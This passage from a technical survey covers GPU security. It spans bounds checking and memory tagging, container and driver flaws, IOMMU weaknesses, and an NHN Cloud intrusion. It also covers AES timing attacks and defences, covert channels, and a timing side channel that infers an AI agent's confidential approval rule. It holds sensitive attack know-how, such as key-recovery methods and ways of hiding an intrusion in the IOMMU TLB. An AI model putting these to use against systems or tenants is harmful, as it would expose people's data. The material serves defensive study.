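- Adding 256 gives 0x12345700, which changes the ninth bit. The hardware compares the pointer before and after the addition, detects the change and sets the size code to zero.
- When the program tries to write through this pointer, the hardware finds the zero and raises an error.

LMI waits for the write because loops often move a pointer one step past the end of a buffer without using it.

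In simulations, LMI slowed programs by only 0.22% on average, but rounding up buffer sizes increased memory use by 19% on average and by up to 93%. A program that requests 200 bytes gets 256, so LMI does not detect a write to byte 220, though the write lands in padding that no other buffer uses. A greater weakness is LMI's lack of support for pointers stored in memory, which rules out pointer-rich programs. Its basic version also leaves copies of a pointer valid after the program frees the buffer.

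Memory tagging instead gives each buffer a small number, the tag, and puts the same number in pointers to that buffer. An access succeeds only if the tags match. Some CPUs already do this, such as the server processors described in *Optimized Memory Tagging on AmpereOne® Processors* (2025). A GPU research design called Lock-and-Key stores an eight-bit tag for every 16 bytes of memory, which takes up space and requires extra memory traffic.

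*Implicit Memory Tagging* (Sullivan, Ibn Ziad and colleagues, 2023) uses ECC to check memory tags without separate tag storage or extra memory accesses. The check bits that ECC already stores depend on the tag as well as the data, so a wrong tag causes the ECC check to fail. Sullivan and colleagues report no slowdown, although Lee, Chung and colleagues list 2.69%.

This design requires ECC, which most consumer GPUs lack. According to Ibn Ziad and colleagues, it also works in 32-byte units, so it misses smaller overflows unless the system pads each buffer to fill whole units. A data error in the same place can hide a wrong tag, and an attacker might cause such an error by flipping bits.

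GPUArmor, from the NVIDIA team behind cuCatch, combines bounds with tags. It keeps a search tree with one 32-byte record per buffer. Searching the tree for every access would be slow, so each SM caches up to eight recent records. This is enough because none of the 28 GPU kernels in the team's main tests used more than seven buffers at a time, even if they had over a thousand available.

For the example's buffer, the record contains the start address 0x12345600, the size 256 and a tag. An instruction added by the compiler finds this record from the original pointer. Before the stray write, another instruction subtracts the start address from the target:

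0x12345700 − 0x12345600 = 0x100 = 256

The valid offsets run from 0 to 255, so the hardware raises an exception before a write outside that range. GPUArmor stores the buffer's exact size, so it would also catch a write to byte 220 of a 200-byte buffer, which LMI allows.

For 8.5% of checks on average, the compiler cannot trace a pointer any further back than the address the program is about to use. If a second buffer starts at 0x12345700, the hardware then finds the second buffer's record, and the offset is a valid 0. Only the tag reveals the error, because the pointer still carries the first buffer's tag. Neighbouring buffers can always have different tags, so GPUArmor can still catch this write. For buffers further apart, it has 126 random tags to choose from, and the chance of catching an error is

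1 − 1/126 ≈ 99.2%.

This is good enough for finding bugs, but less reassuring against an attacker who can keep trying. If the tags change randomly each time, the chance of at least one success passes 50% after 87 attempts. Each failure raises an exception, so the operator should stop the program and investigate. GPUArmor also lets users log the error and continue, which would be a poor choice against such an attacker.

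The current prototype does not cover memory shared through HMM. The CPU may have far more buffers than GPU programs usually do, so the eight-entry cache might no longer be enough. Supporting this memory would also require the CPU to ignore the tags in pointers.

### Availability and speed

Of these defences, only Compute Sanitizer is a standard product. CuSafe, cuCatch and the canary tools are research software that runs on existing GPUs. GPUShield, LMI, Implicit Memory Tagging, Lock-and-Key and GPUArmor require hardware changes, and their reported slowdowns are estimates for GPUs that nobody has built.

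The slowdowns can be compared only where researchers ran the same programs under the same conditions. For example, cuCatch slowed programs by 19% in its original tests but by 36% on the GPU kernels in the GPUArmor paper. The table lists direct comparisons.

| Defences | Slowdown | Test |
|---|---|---|
| GPUArmor and cuCatch | 8% and 36% | 28 GPU kernels, simulated A100 |
| GPUArmor without recompiling and Lock-and-Key | 2.2% and 10% | The same 28 GPU kernels and simulator |
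| LMI and GPUShield, program "needle" | 0.04% and 42.5% | Simulated GPU with 80 SMs |
| LMI and GPUShield, program "LSTM" | 0.0016% and 24% | The same simulator |

Needle and LSTM are unfavourable cases for GPUShield, because its cache of bounds often lacked the entry it needed. Its speed was competitive overall.

Further work might reduce GPUArmor's 8% slowdown, because about six percentage points came from the added instructions interfering with the compiler's optimisations and about two from the checks. But in a stress test in which the 32 threads of a warp each used a different buffer, GPUArmor slowed the program by 65%. GPUArmor slows programs less if they aren't recompiled, but it then relies on tags alone to tell apart buffers that are in use.

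## Isolating tenants in the driver, the container and the host

Bounds checks keep a program inside its own buffers, and page tables keep it out of other tenants' memory. The page tables are only as reliable as the software that writes them. On most shared GPUs, that software is a single driver module in the host's kernel, which serves every tenant and can read or change all their data. Containers and virtual machines add a boundary around each tenant, and the IOMMU limits which host memory the GPU can access.

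### The driver and the GPU's own processor

When a program requests device memory, the driver module allocates free physical pages and enters them in the process's page tables. According to Lin and colleagues, each entry on NVIDIA GPUs has 46 bits for the page's frame number, which is its physical address without the last 12 bits, and two bits that record whether the page is in the GPU's own memory or in main memory. A wrong entry can therefore expose the host's data as well as another tenant's.

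The driver module also creates each program's channels and ties them to that program's address space. Because launches bypass the operating system, the module does most of its checking during this setup.

GPUs have no counterpart to the CPU's privilege levels, which separate ordinary programs from the operating system. Lin and colleagues therefore call software privileged on the GPU if it can do what the driver module can, such as reach any GPU memory or issue control commands. The GPU System Processor (GSP), a small processor on the GPU, also has such powers. Its firmware starts and configures the GPU and manages its resources. Running this code on the GPU keeps it out of the host's operating-system kernel, but all tenants still depend on it.

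The driver also decides which parts of main memory a GPU kernel may use. Zhu, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding The Security of Discrete GPUs*, explain that the driver checks a program's rights once, when the program asks to open a region to the GPU. Later accesses bypass the CPU's memory management unit, so the CPU does not check them.

The team demonstrated an attack that removes that check. Their attacker could briefly load modules into the operating-system kernel and used this to alter the driver in memory. Afterwards, an ordinary program could make the driver give the GPU access to any page of main memory. The team used this access to give a process administrator rights and to change another program's code, which the CPU treated as read-only.

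Zhu and colleagues also broke PixelVault, an earlier research design that kept encryption keys in GPU registers to protect them even from an attacker who controlled the host. PixelVault's designers had used CUDA 4.2, whose debugger could not attach to a running GPU kernel unless it had been compiled for debugging, and they mistook this for a hardware restriction. CUDA 5.0 removed the restriction, which let the debugger read the registers. A design that does not trust the host needs hardware support, which confidential computing provides.

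### How a container gets a GPU

A container normally cannot access the host's GPU. When the container starts, the NVIDIA Container Toolkit provides access by exposing the GPU's device files, which programs use to communicate with the driver module. The toolkit also adds the host's driver libraries, because their version must match the module's.

The toolkit needs administrator rights on the host to do this, and it works on a file system from the container's image, which a tenant may have built. A mistake in handling that image can therefore give the tenant the toolkit's rights.

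The security company Wiz found two such mistakes, both with a severity score of 9.0 out of 10. In the first, CVE-2024-0132, the toolkit checked a file path before using it, and a malicious image could change where the path led in between. This made the host's file system appear inside the container, and an attacker could then take over the host. NVIDIA's first fix, in September 2024, was incomplete, so it released a second in February 2025 under CVE-2025-23359. The original flaw did not affect containers that used the Container Device Interface, a newer method in which a specification on the host lists the files to add.

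The second flaw, CVE-2025-23266, was easier to exploit. One of the toolkit's start-up programs ran with administrator rights on the host but accepted environment settings from the image. A tenant could use one of these settings to make the program load code from the image. Wiz did this with a three-line image definition. NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 1.17.8 of the toolkit in July 2025. Administrators who were unable to update could switch off the start-up program instead.

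An attacker needs the operator to run container images from outsiders, as container clouds normally do. Neither attack involves a GPU kernel, so bounds checks and MIG partitions don't protect against either. Anyone who controls the host can also change the GPU's partitions.

### How the IOMMU checks the GPU

To read main memory, a GPU sends a device address across the bus. The IOMMU looks up this address in an I/O page table, which the operating system maintains. If the table has an entry that permits the access, the IOMMU translates the address into a physical one and allows the access. Otherwise, the IOMMU blocks it. Like a CPU, the IOMMU keeps recent translations in a TLB.

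Withdrawing a page from the GPU therefore takes two steps. The operating system clears the entry in the table, and then it must remove the copy in the TLB, because the hardware does not do this by itself. Zhu and colleagues compared four modes in the Linux of the time, using Intel's IOMMU:

| Mode | Are the GPU's accesses checked? | When does the TLB drop old translations? |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled | No | Not applicable |
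| Pass-through | No; device addresses are physical addresses | Not applicable |
| Deferred | Yes | All at once, after 250 withdrawals or 10 milliseconds |
| Strict | Yes | One at a time, immediately after each withdrawal |

Deferred mode leaves a withdrawn page within the GPU's reach for up to 10 milliseconds. Strict mode avoids this delay, but the researchers found a different weakness in it. Their attacker, who again had temporary control of the operating-system kernel, added a forbidden entry to the table and had the GPU use it once, which left a copy in the TLB. The attacker then erased the entry but not the copy, so the table looked normal while the GPU could still reach the page. Deferred mode defeats this attack because it regularly empties the whole TLB, which strict mode never does. However, the attacker could switch a machine from deferred to strict mode by changing a single variable.

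The hidden translation lasted until other traffic pushed it out of the TLB. On a nearly idle machine, it was still there after a day. It lasted at least an hour while the machine played web radio and a minute while it streamed low-resolution video. With higher-resolution video, the attack failed. A busy cloud server would probably push the translation out quickly, although the team did not test one. The attacker also needed control of the operating-system kernel first, so the attack was a way to hide an intrusion that had already succeeded.

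A simpler problem in 2017 was that many machines did not use the IOMMU at all. Several major Linux distributions shipped with Intel's version disabled, partly because it slowed input and output. NVIDIA's direct transfers between GPUs also required administrators to turn it off.

A working IOMMU confines the GPU to the pages that the driver has opened to it, but does not check what the GPU writes there. Lin and colleagues bypassed it by corrupting driver data that the GPU was allowed to change. The IOMMU also identifies only which device sent a request, so when tenants share a GPU through time slicing, MPS or containers alone, only the GPU's page tables separate them. Recent vGPU products can give each virtual machine's share of the GPU its own device identity, which lets the IOMMU tell the machines apart.

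### The NHN Cloud intrusion

On December 6, 2026, NHN Cloud, one of South Korea's largest cloud providers, disclosed an intrusion at its data centre in Gwangju. *NHN클라우드 광주 데이터센터 해킹* (이, 2026), a summary of the company's notice in the newspaper Herald Business, reports that the first attempt came at 5:25 a.m. on November 29. The attackers exploited a flaw in NVIDIA's GPU driver to enter containers, and NHN Cloud found signs that some customers' virtual servers on a compromised hypervisor had communicated with outside machines. The Chinese financial site 东方财富网 reports in *英伟达GPU驱动漏洞成突破口* (2026) that the attackers reached the containers before the hypervisor.

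NHN Cloud initially said it had not confirmed any leak of personal data. Two days later, NHN Payco, a payment company in the same group, announced that data on about 5.7 million users and 360,000 merchants had leaked on the afternoon of December 5. 이 (2026), *NHN페이코 해킹에 개인정보 570만건 유출*, a report for the news agency Yonhap, traces this leak to the Gwangju intrusion. The attackers thus took the data six days after the first attempt and one day before the public notice. Users' names, phone numbers and account numbers were encrypted, but their dates of birth and nationalities were not. NHN Payco says the encryption keys did not leak.

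NHN Cloud has not named the driver flaws. ThreatRoundup's *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud's Hypervisor* (2026) lists five serious driver flaws that became public on September 30, but it is unknown whether the attackers used any of them. Most of the five let an attacker run code and gain further privileges.

It is also unclear how a driver flaw led from a container to the hypervisor. The container and the hypervisor may have run on the same operating-system kernel. KVM, the standard hypervisor on Linux, is part of that kernel, and so is the driver module, so an attacker who can run code in the driver also controls KVM. If they did share a kernel, loading the GPU driver for some customers' containers put other customers' virtual machines at risk, including any that never used a GPU.

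### Patching and a narrower interface

Patching fixes known flaws without reducing speed, but it interrupts work. An administrator cannot replace the driver module while programs are using it, so every tenant on the server has to stop or move. Long training jobs have to save their state and restart, which gives operators a reason to delay. NHN Cloud's attackers may have used one of the September flaws, in which case the company had 60 days to install a fix before the first attempt. Patching could not have stopped them if they used an unknown flaw.

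An operator can also reduce the driver code that tenants can reach by setting the toolkit to give a container only the libraries for computing, not those for graphics and video. Tenants who don't need graphics or video lose nothing, but a malicious program can include its own library and send commands straight to the device files.

Filtering those commands is harder. Linux can block specific system calls for each container, but programs send nearly all driver commands through one system call, ioctl, and put the details in a data structure in memory. The standard filter can check the command's number but not the structure's contents.

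Google's gVisor, an open-source sandbox, places its own small kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the container and the host. Its nvproxy component forwards only the NVIDIA driver commands on an approved list. This blocks attacks through rarely used commands, but attackers can still exploit flaws in permitted ones. The list must also be updated when NVIDIA changes its driver, so gVisor supports only certain driver versions. gVisor should mainly slow set-up and memory allocation, because GPU kernels launch through the doorbell without a system call. For the same reason, nvproxy cannot inspect GPU kernels.

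### Virtual machines and whole GPUs

Kata Containers, another open-source project, runs each container or group of containers in a small virtual machine with its own operating-system kernel. If the driver module and the toolkit's privileged code run inside that machine, an attacker who exploits either one controls only the machine they already rent, and would still need a flaw in the hypervisor or the GPU to reach other tenants. Each virtual machine uses extra memory, adds startup time and needs its own GPU or vGPU.

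Passing a whole GPU through to the virtual machine keeps NVIDIA's driver off the host. The tenant's own driver controls the GPU, and the IOMMU confines the GPU to that virtual machine's memory. The IOMMU's pass-through mode is a separate setting that would remove this protection.

Nobody else can use the GPU while its tenant leaves it idle. The host must also keep the virtual machine's memory in place for as long as the GPU might access it, so it cannot give unused parts to other virtual machines. On servers with several GPUs, the switches that connect them can carry data between GPUs without going through the IOMMU. An administrator can force this traffic through the IOMMU, but that slows the transfers.

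A tenant who controls the driver may also be able to attack the GPU's firmware. Zhu and colleagues showed this on older NVIDIA GPUs by loading altered code onto one of the chip's auxiliary processors, from which it could read and write main memory. NVIDIA has since made its GPUs check signatures on sensitive firmware, which prevents attackers from simply replacing it but not from exploiting a bug in signed code. An operator should therefore clear the GPU's memory, reset the GPU and verify its firmware before the next tenant uses it.

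Unlike whole-GPU pass-through, vGPU runs NVIDIA software on the host. A flaw in that software, CVE-2024-0085, let unprivileged users carry out privileged operations on the host, according to the vulnerability database GCVE. It affected releases up to 13.10, 16.5 and 17.1. Another flaw, CVE-2025-23285, was in the Virtual GPU Manager, which runs beside the hypervisor. GCVE (2025) rates it medium because a virtual machine could use it to disrupt service, and does not mention data theft. Virtual machines reduce what a tenant can attack on the host, and whole-GPU pass-through reduces it further than vGPU does.

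### Rewriting GPU code before it runs

An operator can also isolate tenants on a shared GPU by rewriting their code. Guardian, a research system that Pavlidakis and colleagues presented in 2024, runs several tenants' GPU kernels in one address space and gives each tenant its own partition. It intercepts calls to the GPU and rewrites every GPU kernel so that the kernel cannot access memory outside its tenant's partition.

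One way to do this is to force every address into the tenant's partition. Suppose the partition is the 4 GB that start at 0x700000000. Four gigabytes are 2³² bytes, so the rewritten code keeps the lowest 32 bits of every address and replaces the rest with the partition's upper bits. A write to 0x912345600, in another tenant's partition, becomes a write to 0x712345600. The faulty program may damage its own data but not the other tenant's.

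This method adds only a couple of instructions per memory access. Guardian slowed machine-learning programs by about 9% on average. The method requires partition sizes to be powers of two, which can waste memory. A tenant's out-of-bounds access also produces wrong results, whereas a bounds check would raise an error.

Guardian adds its checks by rewriting PTX, the intermediate language that NVIDIA's compiler produces, so it cannot handle a program that contains only machine code. The program must also have no way to skip or remove the checks. Guo and colleagues found that a GPU may run data as code, so a tenant could write new instructions into its own partition and run them without the checks. To prevent this, the operator has to keep code outside the tenants' partitions and restrict jumps as well as memory accesses.

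Rewriting also leaves the driver's flaws in place, although intercepting calls makes them harder to reach. For tenants who don't trust each other, it is a weaker choice than separate virtual machines, because one mistake in the rewriting tool exposes everyone's memory.

### Looking for hidden malware and mining

Monitoring can limit the damage when prevention fails, but it is difficult on GPUs. In 2017, Zhu and colleagues knew of no tools for detecting malware on a GPU and very little research on the subject. No public interface let security software on the CPU see the GPU's page tables. Such software could inspect the IOMMU's tables, but the team knew of no product that did, and their TLB technique would have left no trace in them.

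Checking the driver's code in memory against a known copy would catch an alteration only while it was present. An attacker could give the GPU access to the desired memory pages and then restore the original code. Preventing the alteration is more dependable. Linux can refuse to load modules without a valid signature, which blocks the most direct version of this attack but not one that begins with a flaw in the operating-system kernel. The added burden is small, though administrators have to sign any driver they build themselves.

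When the CPU process that launched a GPU kernel ends, the driver stops the kernel and reclaims its memory. Unlike malware in the GPU's firmware, ordinary GPU malware therefore needs a running CPU process, which normal security tools can find.

Cryptocurrency mining is easier to notice because it needs the GPU for long periods. Operators can watch for steady high load and power use, unfamiliar processes and connections to known mining services. Load alone is poor evidence because training a neural network can look similar. Miners can also avoid detection by reducing their GPU use or routing their connections through another server. After an alert, operators should therefore check the account and its network traffic before stopping a customer's job. Spending limits also help, because miners often use stolen accounts.

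An operator can monitor less when a tenant has a whole GPU, because NVIDIA's usual monitoring tools then work only inside the tenant's virtual machine. The host can still observe that virtual machine's network traffic and main memory, and the server's power use. Where tenants share a GPU, an operator should keep detailed monitoring data away from ordinary users, who could use it to spy on one another.

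Network records may be the most useful of these sources. In the NHN Cloud case, the published signs of compromise included customers' servers communicating with outside machines. According to ThreatRoundup, the company gave customers two internet addresses to look for in their own records.

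## Changing memory access patterns to defeat timing attacks

Bounds checks, containers and virtual machines do not hide how long a program takes. An encryption service can keep its key in GPU memory that no other tenant can read and still reveal the key to a customer who sends it data and times the replies. The customer doesn't need to run any code on the GPU, so giving the service its own GPU doesn't help. The leak comes from the service's own memory accesses, and the remedy is to make their timing independent of the key.

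### Why some loads take longer

Coalescing makes a load's duration depend on its addresses, since scattered addresses need more memory transactions. The layout of the on-chip memory that holds the L1 cache and shared memory has the same effect. This memory has 32 banks, and consecutive four-byte words lie in consecutive banks. If several threads of a warp need different words from the same bank, the hardware serves them one after another, causing a delay called a bank conflict.

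Han and Talbot (2026), in *Dissecting the GPU Load/Store Unit and Exposing Its Security Risks*, measured these delays on NVIDIA's V100, A100 and H100. The load/store unit is the part of the SM that handles almost every memory instruction. On the A100 and H100, a load of four bytes per thread that finds all its data in L1 takes

32 + (*L* − 1) + 2(*B* − 1) clock cycles.

*B* is the number of different words the warp needs from the busiest bank. *L* is the number of cache lines assigned to the busiest of four units that compare tags, the labels that identify cache lines. Before L1 reads any data, these units check the tag for every line the load touches. A hash of the address decides which unit checks each line, and each unit checks one line per cycle.

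If 32 threads read neighbouring words, *L* and *B* are both 1 and the load takes 32 cycles. If they read 32 different lines that all map to one tag unit and one bank, the load takes 32 + 31 + 62 = 125 cycles. Both cases use the same instruction, so the difference depends only on the addresses.

A load from shared memory needs no tag check and takes 24 + 2(*B* − 1) cycles. On the V100, shared-memory loads instead start at 20 cycles, and the penalty for bank conflicts in L1 stops growing after four words per bank.

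### From timings to an AES key

The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) is the most widely used cipher. Many AES programs replace part of the arithmetic with lookups in precomputed tables, and the key determines which entries they read. In 2016, Jiang, Fei and Kaeli used this dependence on the key to recover a complete AES key from a commercial GPU. *RCoal*, by Kadam, Zhang and Jog, explains the attack step by step because the paper's defence is designed to counter it.

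AES-128 processes data in ten rounds and mixes a different 16-byte round key into the data each time. In the last round, a thread computes each byte *c* of the encrypted output as

*c* = T4[*i*] ⊕ *k*,

where T4 is a table of 256 entries, *i* is the index of the entry, *k* is one byte of the last round key and ⊕ combines two values bit by bit. The attacker receives *c*. For any guess of *k*, they can undo both steps and calculate the index:

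*i* = T4⁻¹[*c* ⊕ *k*].

Each thread encrypts 16 bytes of the message, so a warp makes 32 of these lookups at once. In Kadam and colleagues' set-up, T4 fills 16 memory blocks. The attacker uses the 32 output bytes to calculate the 32 indices for one guess, then counts how many of the 16 blocks the indices fall into. This count is the predicted number of memory transactions for that guess.

The attacker repeats the calculation for many messages and compares the predicted numbers *N* with the measured times *D*. The measure is the correlation

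*ρ* = [mean(*N* × *D*) − mean(*N*) × mean(*D*)] / (σ_*N* × σ_*D*),

where σ is the standard deviation. A wrong guess predicts numbers that have little to do with the real ones, so its correlation is close to zero. The right guess has the highest correlation. The attacker needs only 256 guesses for each of the 16 key bytes, or 4,096 in total, compared with 2¹²⁸ possible keys. The last round key is enough because the procedure that derives it from the main key is reversible.

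A GPU's parallelism makes timing attacks harder in one respect. Mittal and colleagues point out that when many encryptions run at once, an attacker can't time them individually because the slowest one dominates the total. The attack still works by using the warp with the most predicted transactions. According to Kadam and colleagues, Jiang's team needed about a million clean timings, which took half an hour to collect.

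The number of timings an attacker needs, *S*, depends on the correlation of the right guess:

*S* ≈ 2*Z*² / *ρ*².

*Z* reflects the success rate the attacker wants. For 99%, 2*Z*² is about 11. If the correlation is 0.1, the attacker needs about 11 / 0.01 = 1,100 timings. If a defence reduces the correlation tenfold, to 0.01, the attacker needs about 11 / 0.0001 = 110,000, a hundred times as many. The same defence would lengthen Jiang's attack from half an hour to about two days. Random noise can therefore delay an attacker considerably, but the attack remains possible unless the correlation is zero.

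### Randomised coalescing

The simplest way to stop the number of memory transactions from depending on the key is to turn coalescing off, so that every lookup by a full warp causes 32 transactions. But in Kadam and colleagues' simulations, AES took up to 178% longer without coalescing and made 2.7 times as many memory accesses.

RCoal, published in 2018, is a compromise. It divides each warp into groups and merges requests only within a group. Suppose four threads read addresses 0, 4, 7 and 9, and each memory block has four bytes. Addresses 4 and 7 are in the same block, so normal coalescing produces three transactions. If RCoal groups the first two threads together and the last two together, it produces four. If it groups the middle two together, it produces three.

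RCoal assigns the threads of a warp to groups at random. If the groups were equal in size and filled in a fixed order, an attacker could work out the number of groups from the running time and include it in the prediction, and the correlation would be as high as before. RCoal can also vary the group sizes, which leaves some large groups and so preserves more of the benefit of coalescing.

With four equal groups and random assignment, the calculated correlation falls from 1 to 0.20, and an attacker needs 24 times as many timings. With 16 groups it falls to 0.03, and the attacker needs 961 times as many. The slowdown ranged from 5% to 28% for short messages that fit into one warp. For messages 32 times as long, the variant with random group sizes slowed AES by 29% to 76%.

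Kadam and colleagues estimate that collecting 961 million timings would take 20 days, which they consider impractical. That seems optimistic, since a server may well use the same key for longer.

A larger problem is that *RCoal* switched off the simulated GPU's caches and the registers that track cache misses. These registers merge repeated requests for a line that is already on its way from memory. A later paper, *BCoal*, by Kadam, Zhang and Jog, switched both back on and recovered a key byte despite RCoal. The extra transactions that RCoal creates are mostly duplicates, and the registers merged them again. Leaving the caches and registers off is impractical, because AES with RCoal's strictest setting then took more than nine times as long on the longest messages as it did on a normal GPU.

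### Padding to a fixed number of transactions

BCoal, from 2020, adds dummy transactions until the total reaches a preset number, called a bucket. If a lookup needs 12 transactions and the bucket is 16, BCoal adds four.

This requires less extra traffic than turning coalescing off. With random data, 32 lookups in a table of 16 blocks touch on average

16 × (1 − (15/16)³²) ≈ 14 blocks,

so BCoal usually adds only about two transactions, whereas a GPU without coalescing adds 18.

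The dummy transactions have to behave like real ones. Each must go to a different block, or the hardware merges it with another request, and all must go to the same table as the real lookups. When Kadam and colleagues took dummy addresses from the program's whole memory, the caches treated them differently from real lookups. The attacker could then average out their effect, and the key byte leaked.

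With a single bucket of 16, the number of transactions no longer varies, so its correlation with the key is zero, but AES ran 15% slower. The program also contains many loads that need only one transaction, and adding a bucket of 1 for these reduced the slowdown to 5%.

Kadam and colleagues calculate that an attacker would need 37 times as many timings to break the version with two buckets. This estimate is pessimistic because it assumes that the attacker can see the number of transactions before padding. Since 32 random lookups almost never fall into the same block, nearly all of them go into the bucket of 16, and the real leak should be much smaller.

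BCoal also works for programs other than AES. With buckets of 1, 16 and 32, a broad set of GPU programs ran 1.15% slower on average. Badly chosen buckets can slow a program far more, especially without a small bucket for loads that coalesce well.

Both designs require new hardware, and the team tested them only on a simulated GPU with 15 SMs. *GhostLeg* argues that earlier defences slow programs too much and proposes another hardware design that restricts coalescing selectively.

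### Bank conflicts and tag checks

RCoal and BCoal address only the number of memory transactions. According to Han and Talbot, this number alone is no longer enough to recover a key on current GPUs, because caches can fetch part of a line. Attackers have to combine the count with the time difference between L1 hits and misses. But Han and Talbot recovered full AES-128 keys without counting transactions.

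The attack used Jiang's method but changed the quantity predicted for each guess. For a standard 1 KB T4 table in ordinary device memory, that quantity was the number of words needed from the busiest bank. The table has eight words in each bank, and most lookups needed between one and four from the busiest one. These small differences were enough to recover all 16 key bytes on the H100 from 25 million timings.

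To test tag checks separately, they removed the bank conflicts by storing 32 copies of the table, one per bank, so that each thread of a warp reads from its own bank. Programmers commonly use this layout to avoid bank conflicts. Each table entry then fills a whole cache line, so the table takes up 256 lines instead of eight, and the work of the four tag units depends much more on the key. The attack recovered the full key after eight million timings on the V100 and one million on the H100, where the layout made the attack 25 times easier.

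Han and Talbot measured time on the GPU itself and started each run with the table outside the caches, so a remote attacker would face more noise. If noise reduced the correlation tenfold, the attack on the standard table would need 2.5 billion timings. At the speed of Jiang's attack, that would take 52 days instead of half a day. The attack on the copied table would take only about two days.

The study did not test RCoal or BCoal, but its formula suggests that BCoal would stop the tag units' delay from depending on the key if the bucket were as large as the standard table. Every lookup would then request the whole table, so the tag units would always check the same lines. Bank conflicts would remain, because padding doesn't change which words the threads need. For the table with 32 copies, padding to 32 transactions would keep the number of lines constant but not how they are spread over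 the four tag units, so some of the leak would probably remain.

RCoal divides a warp into groups, which could also randomly change the warp's bank conflicts and tag checks, but nobody has measured whether this helps.

### Changing the program instead

One option that needs no new hardware is to put the table in shared memory, where loads involve neither coalescing nor tag checks. Bank conflicts remain, and Jiang, Fei and Kaeli used them to recover a key in a later attack. Han and Talbot found that bank conflicts add the same delay to L1 loads on the A100 and H100, so keeping the table out of shared memory doesn't solve the problem.

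Storing 32 copies of the table in shared memory should remove all three delays. Each thread would read from its own bank, so *B* would always be 1 and every load would take the minimum of 24 cycles on the A100 or H100. This is a prediction from Han and Talbot's formula, since they tested the copies only in ordinary device memory. The layout may slow the program only slightly or even speed it up, since Tezcan introduced it in 2021 to make AES faster. The main drawback is that the 32 copies of one table take up 32 KB of an SM's on-chip memory. A program with five tables would need 160 KB, which leaves less for the L1 cache.

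Scatter-and-gather, a related method, arranges a table so that every lookup touches the same memory locations, whatever the index. It works best in shared memory, because on some older NVIDIA GPUs load times varied even when all of a warp's accesses fell into one cache line. An AES program that protects the first and last rounds this way encrypted 301 gigabits per second on a GTX 1080 and 261 on an RTX 2080.

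The most thorough solution is constant-time code, which never uses a secret to choose an address or a branch. For AES, this means computing the table entries with logical operations instead of looking them up, as in bitslicing. The program must be rewritten and executes more instructions, but it need not be slow, because GPUs are fast at simple bitwise operations. Another option is to encrypt on the CPU, since modern server processors have AES instructions that use no tables.

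A service can also hide the total time by delaying each reply until one of a few preset times, as Köpf and Dürmuth proposed in 2009. This covers every source of timing variation that a remote customer could measure, including undiscovered ones. A single preset time makes every reply take as long as the slowest, while several leak a little information through which one the service uses. The scheme does not protect against a tenant on the same GPU who can observe the computation directly.

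The table shows how each defence affects the three delays on an A100 or H100. The entries for tag checks and bank conflicts are inferences from Han and Talbot's formula.

| Defence | Number of transactions | Tag checks | Bank conflicts | Slowdown of AES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCoal | Harder to exploit, if caches and miss registers are off | Unknown | Unknown | 5–28% for short messages, plus the loss of caches |
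| BCoal, one bucket for the whole table | Hidden | Hidden | Exposed | 15% |
| One table in shared memory | Avoided | Avoided | Exposed | Not measured |
| 32 copies in device memory | Exposed | Exposed | Avoided | Not measured |
| 32 copies in shared memory | Avoided | Avoided | Avoided | Probably small; 32 KB per table |
| Constant-time code without tables | Avoided | Avoided | Avoided | Depends on the program |
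| Fixed reply times | Hidden from remote customers | Hidden from remote customers | Hidden from remote customers | Up to the slowest case |

### The same delays between tenants

Tenants who share an SM under MPS also compete for its banks and tag units. Han and Talbot used this contention to build two covert channels, in which the sender signals a 1 by keeping the banks or the tag units busy.

| GPU | Channel through tag units | Channel through banks |
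|---|---|---|
| V100 | 20.0 Mb/s | 11.4 Mb/s |
| A100 | 27.0 Mb/s | 18.0 Mb/s |
| H100 | 44.0 Mb/s | 29.3 Mb/s |

Error rates were below 1% at all of these speeds. Each speed is the total for the whole GPU, with one sender and one receiver on every SM. Speeds are higher on newer GPUs partly because they have more SMs and partly because each SM can carry more bits per second. At 44 megabits per second, sending the weights of a language model with seven billion 16-bit parameters would take about 42 minutes, compared with five months over Nazaraliyev and colleagues' channel on the GH200.

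Competition for the load/store unit can also stop a neighbour's work. On the A100 and H100, a warp that always has another load ready can block a warp that started later on the same quarter of the SM. A blocked load may wait about 32,000 cycles. A GPU kernel finishes only when its last block of threads does, so one hostile warp can delay the whole kernel. Han and Talbot slowed a matrix multiplication, the main operation in neural networks, by a factor of 750 on the A100 and 563 on the H100. The V100 did not have this flaw, and kernels that rarely access memory were barely affected.

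Defences that hide a program's own access pattern don't prevent this blocking, because the attacker controls the competing loads. A fairer scheduler inside the load/store unit would prevent it but require new hardware. MIG already prevents it by giving each tenant separate SMs, which should also stop both covert channels because they work only within an SM. Tenants may still compete for caches and TLBs elsewhere on the chip.

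## Partitioning one GPU between tenants

Giving each tenant separate SMs closes the load/store-unit channels that Han and Talbot built, but the SMs still share the on-chip network, the L2 cache and the last-level TLB. Tenants who take turns on the GPU also share a scheduler. Any of these shared components can reveal what another tenant is doing.

An operator can clear a GPU between tenants' turns or divide it among them. Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) is NVIDIA's strongest way to divide a single GPU, but researchers have repeatedly found functions that MIG instances still share.

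### How tenants observe each other

Caches and TLBs keep traces of earlier accesses. An attacker can detect them by filling part of a cache and later timing its own loads, a method called Prime+Probe. The traces outlast the victim's turn, so the attack can work even if the two tenants never run at the same time. Wang and Oswald describe a covert channel through the L2 cache that carried 10.9 kilobytes (about 87,000 bits) per second, and one through the last-level TLB that carried 81,000 bits per second under MPS.

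The on-chip network retains nothing, so an attacker must use it at the same time as the victim and measure the delay. NVIDIA's GPUs group SMs into pairs and the pairs into larger clusters. The SMs in a pair or cluster compete for its connection to the rest of the chip, and in 2021 researchers built a covert channel from this competition. But *TunneLs for Bootlegging* (Zhang, Allen and colleagues, 2023) points out that this channel cannot cross between MIG instances, because MIG assigns each whole cluster to one instance.

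Time slicing also leaks how long each program's turns last. An attacker can run a simple loop that normally takes a known time. If the loop takes longer, the GPU must have spent the extra time on another program. *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) used this delay to measure the length of a victim's turns. The pattern of lengths can identify the victim's program, even if it does not compete with the attacker's program for a cache.

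*PolicySniff* (Fu, Shao and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to an AI agent whose confidential instructions contained one of two rules about when to ask for approval. The attacker knew both rules and the agent's tasks, and had already timed each combination. The agent's software also ran each selected part of its model as separate work, which made the timing more revealing. Under these conditions, which favoured the attacker, the attack identified the active rule with 89% to 94% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

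The attacker and the agent shared a MIG instance, where processes still take turns, which is another reason to give each tenant its own. The probing was also easy to notice because it raised the agent's median response time from 2.5 to 7.5 seconds.

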